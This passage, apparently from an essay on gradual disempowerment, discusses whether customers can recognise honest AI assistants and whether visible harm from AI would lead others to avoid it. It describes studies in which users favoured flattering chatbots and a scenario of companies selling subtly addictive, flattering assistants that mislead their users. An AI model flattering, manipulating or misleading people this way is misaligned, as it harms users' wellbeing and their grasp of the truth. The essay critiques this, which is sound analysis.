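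Customers can see whether a chatbot shows advertisements, but they are much worse at judging whether it tells the truth. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". A company that made its assistant more honest might therefore look less honest to its customers. Independent tests could help if customers cared enough about the results to choose an assistant they enjoyed less.

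The researcher Tom Davidson gives a different reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and money, while people who choose what is good for them will visibly do well, and that others, including the next generation, will copy the second group. This resembles Hayek's appeal to the example of one's fellows. Its advantage over the other two replies is that the person who is harmed needn't notice or mind, as long as other people do.

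For that to work, other people have to be able to see the harm. Lung cancer usually takes decades to appear, and in the meantime many smokers looked healthy and glamorous. If someone becomes slightly less satisfied with their friends, nobody else may ever notice. Onlookers must also still value what the person has lost. If they too have come to prefer a chatbot's company, they may think a neighbour who rarely goes out is doing well.

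Davidson says his argument is not conclusive, and he sketches how it could fail. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and sellers offer assistants that are subtly addictive and flatter people into using them more. Some companies still sell truthful AI, and people can see others using it, but most customers don't want it. They treat warnings from its users as attacks on their own status, and ignore careful studies showing that their own assistants mislead them.
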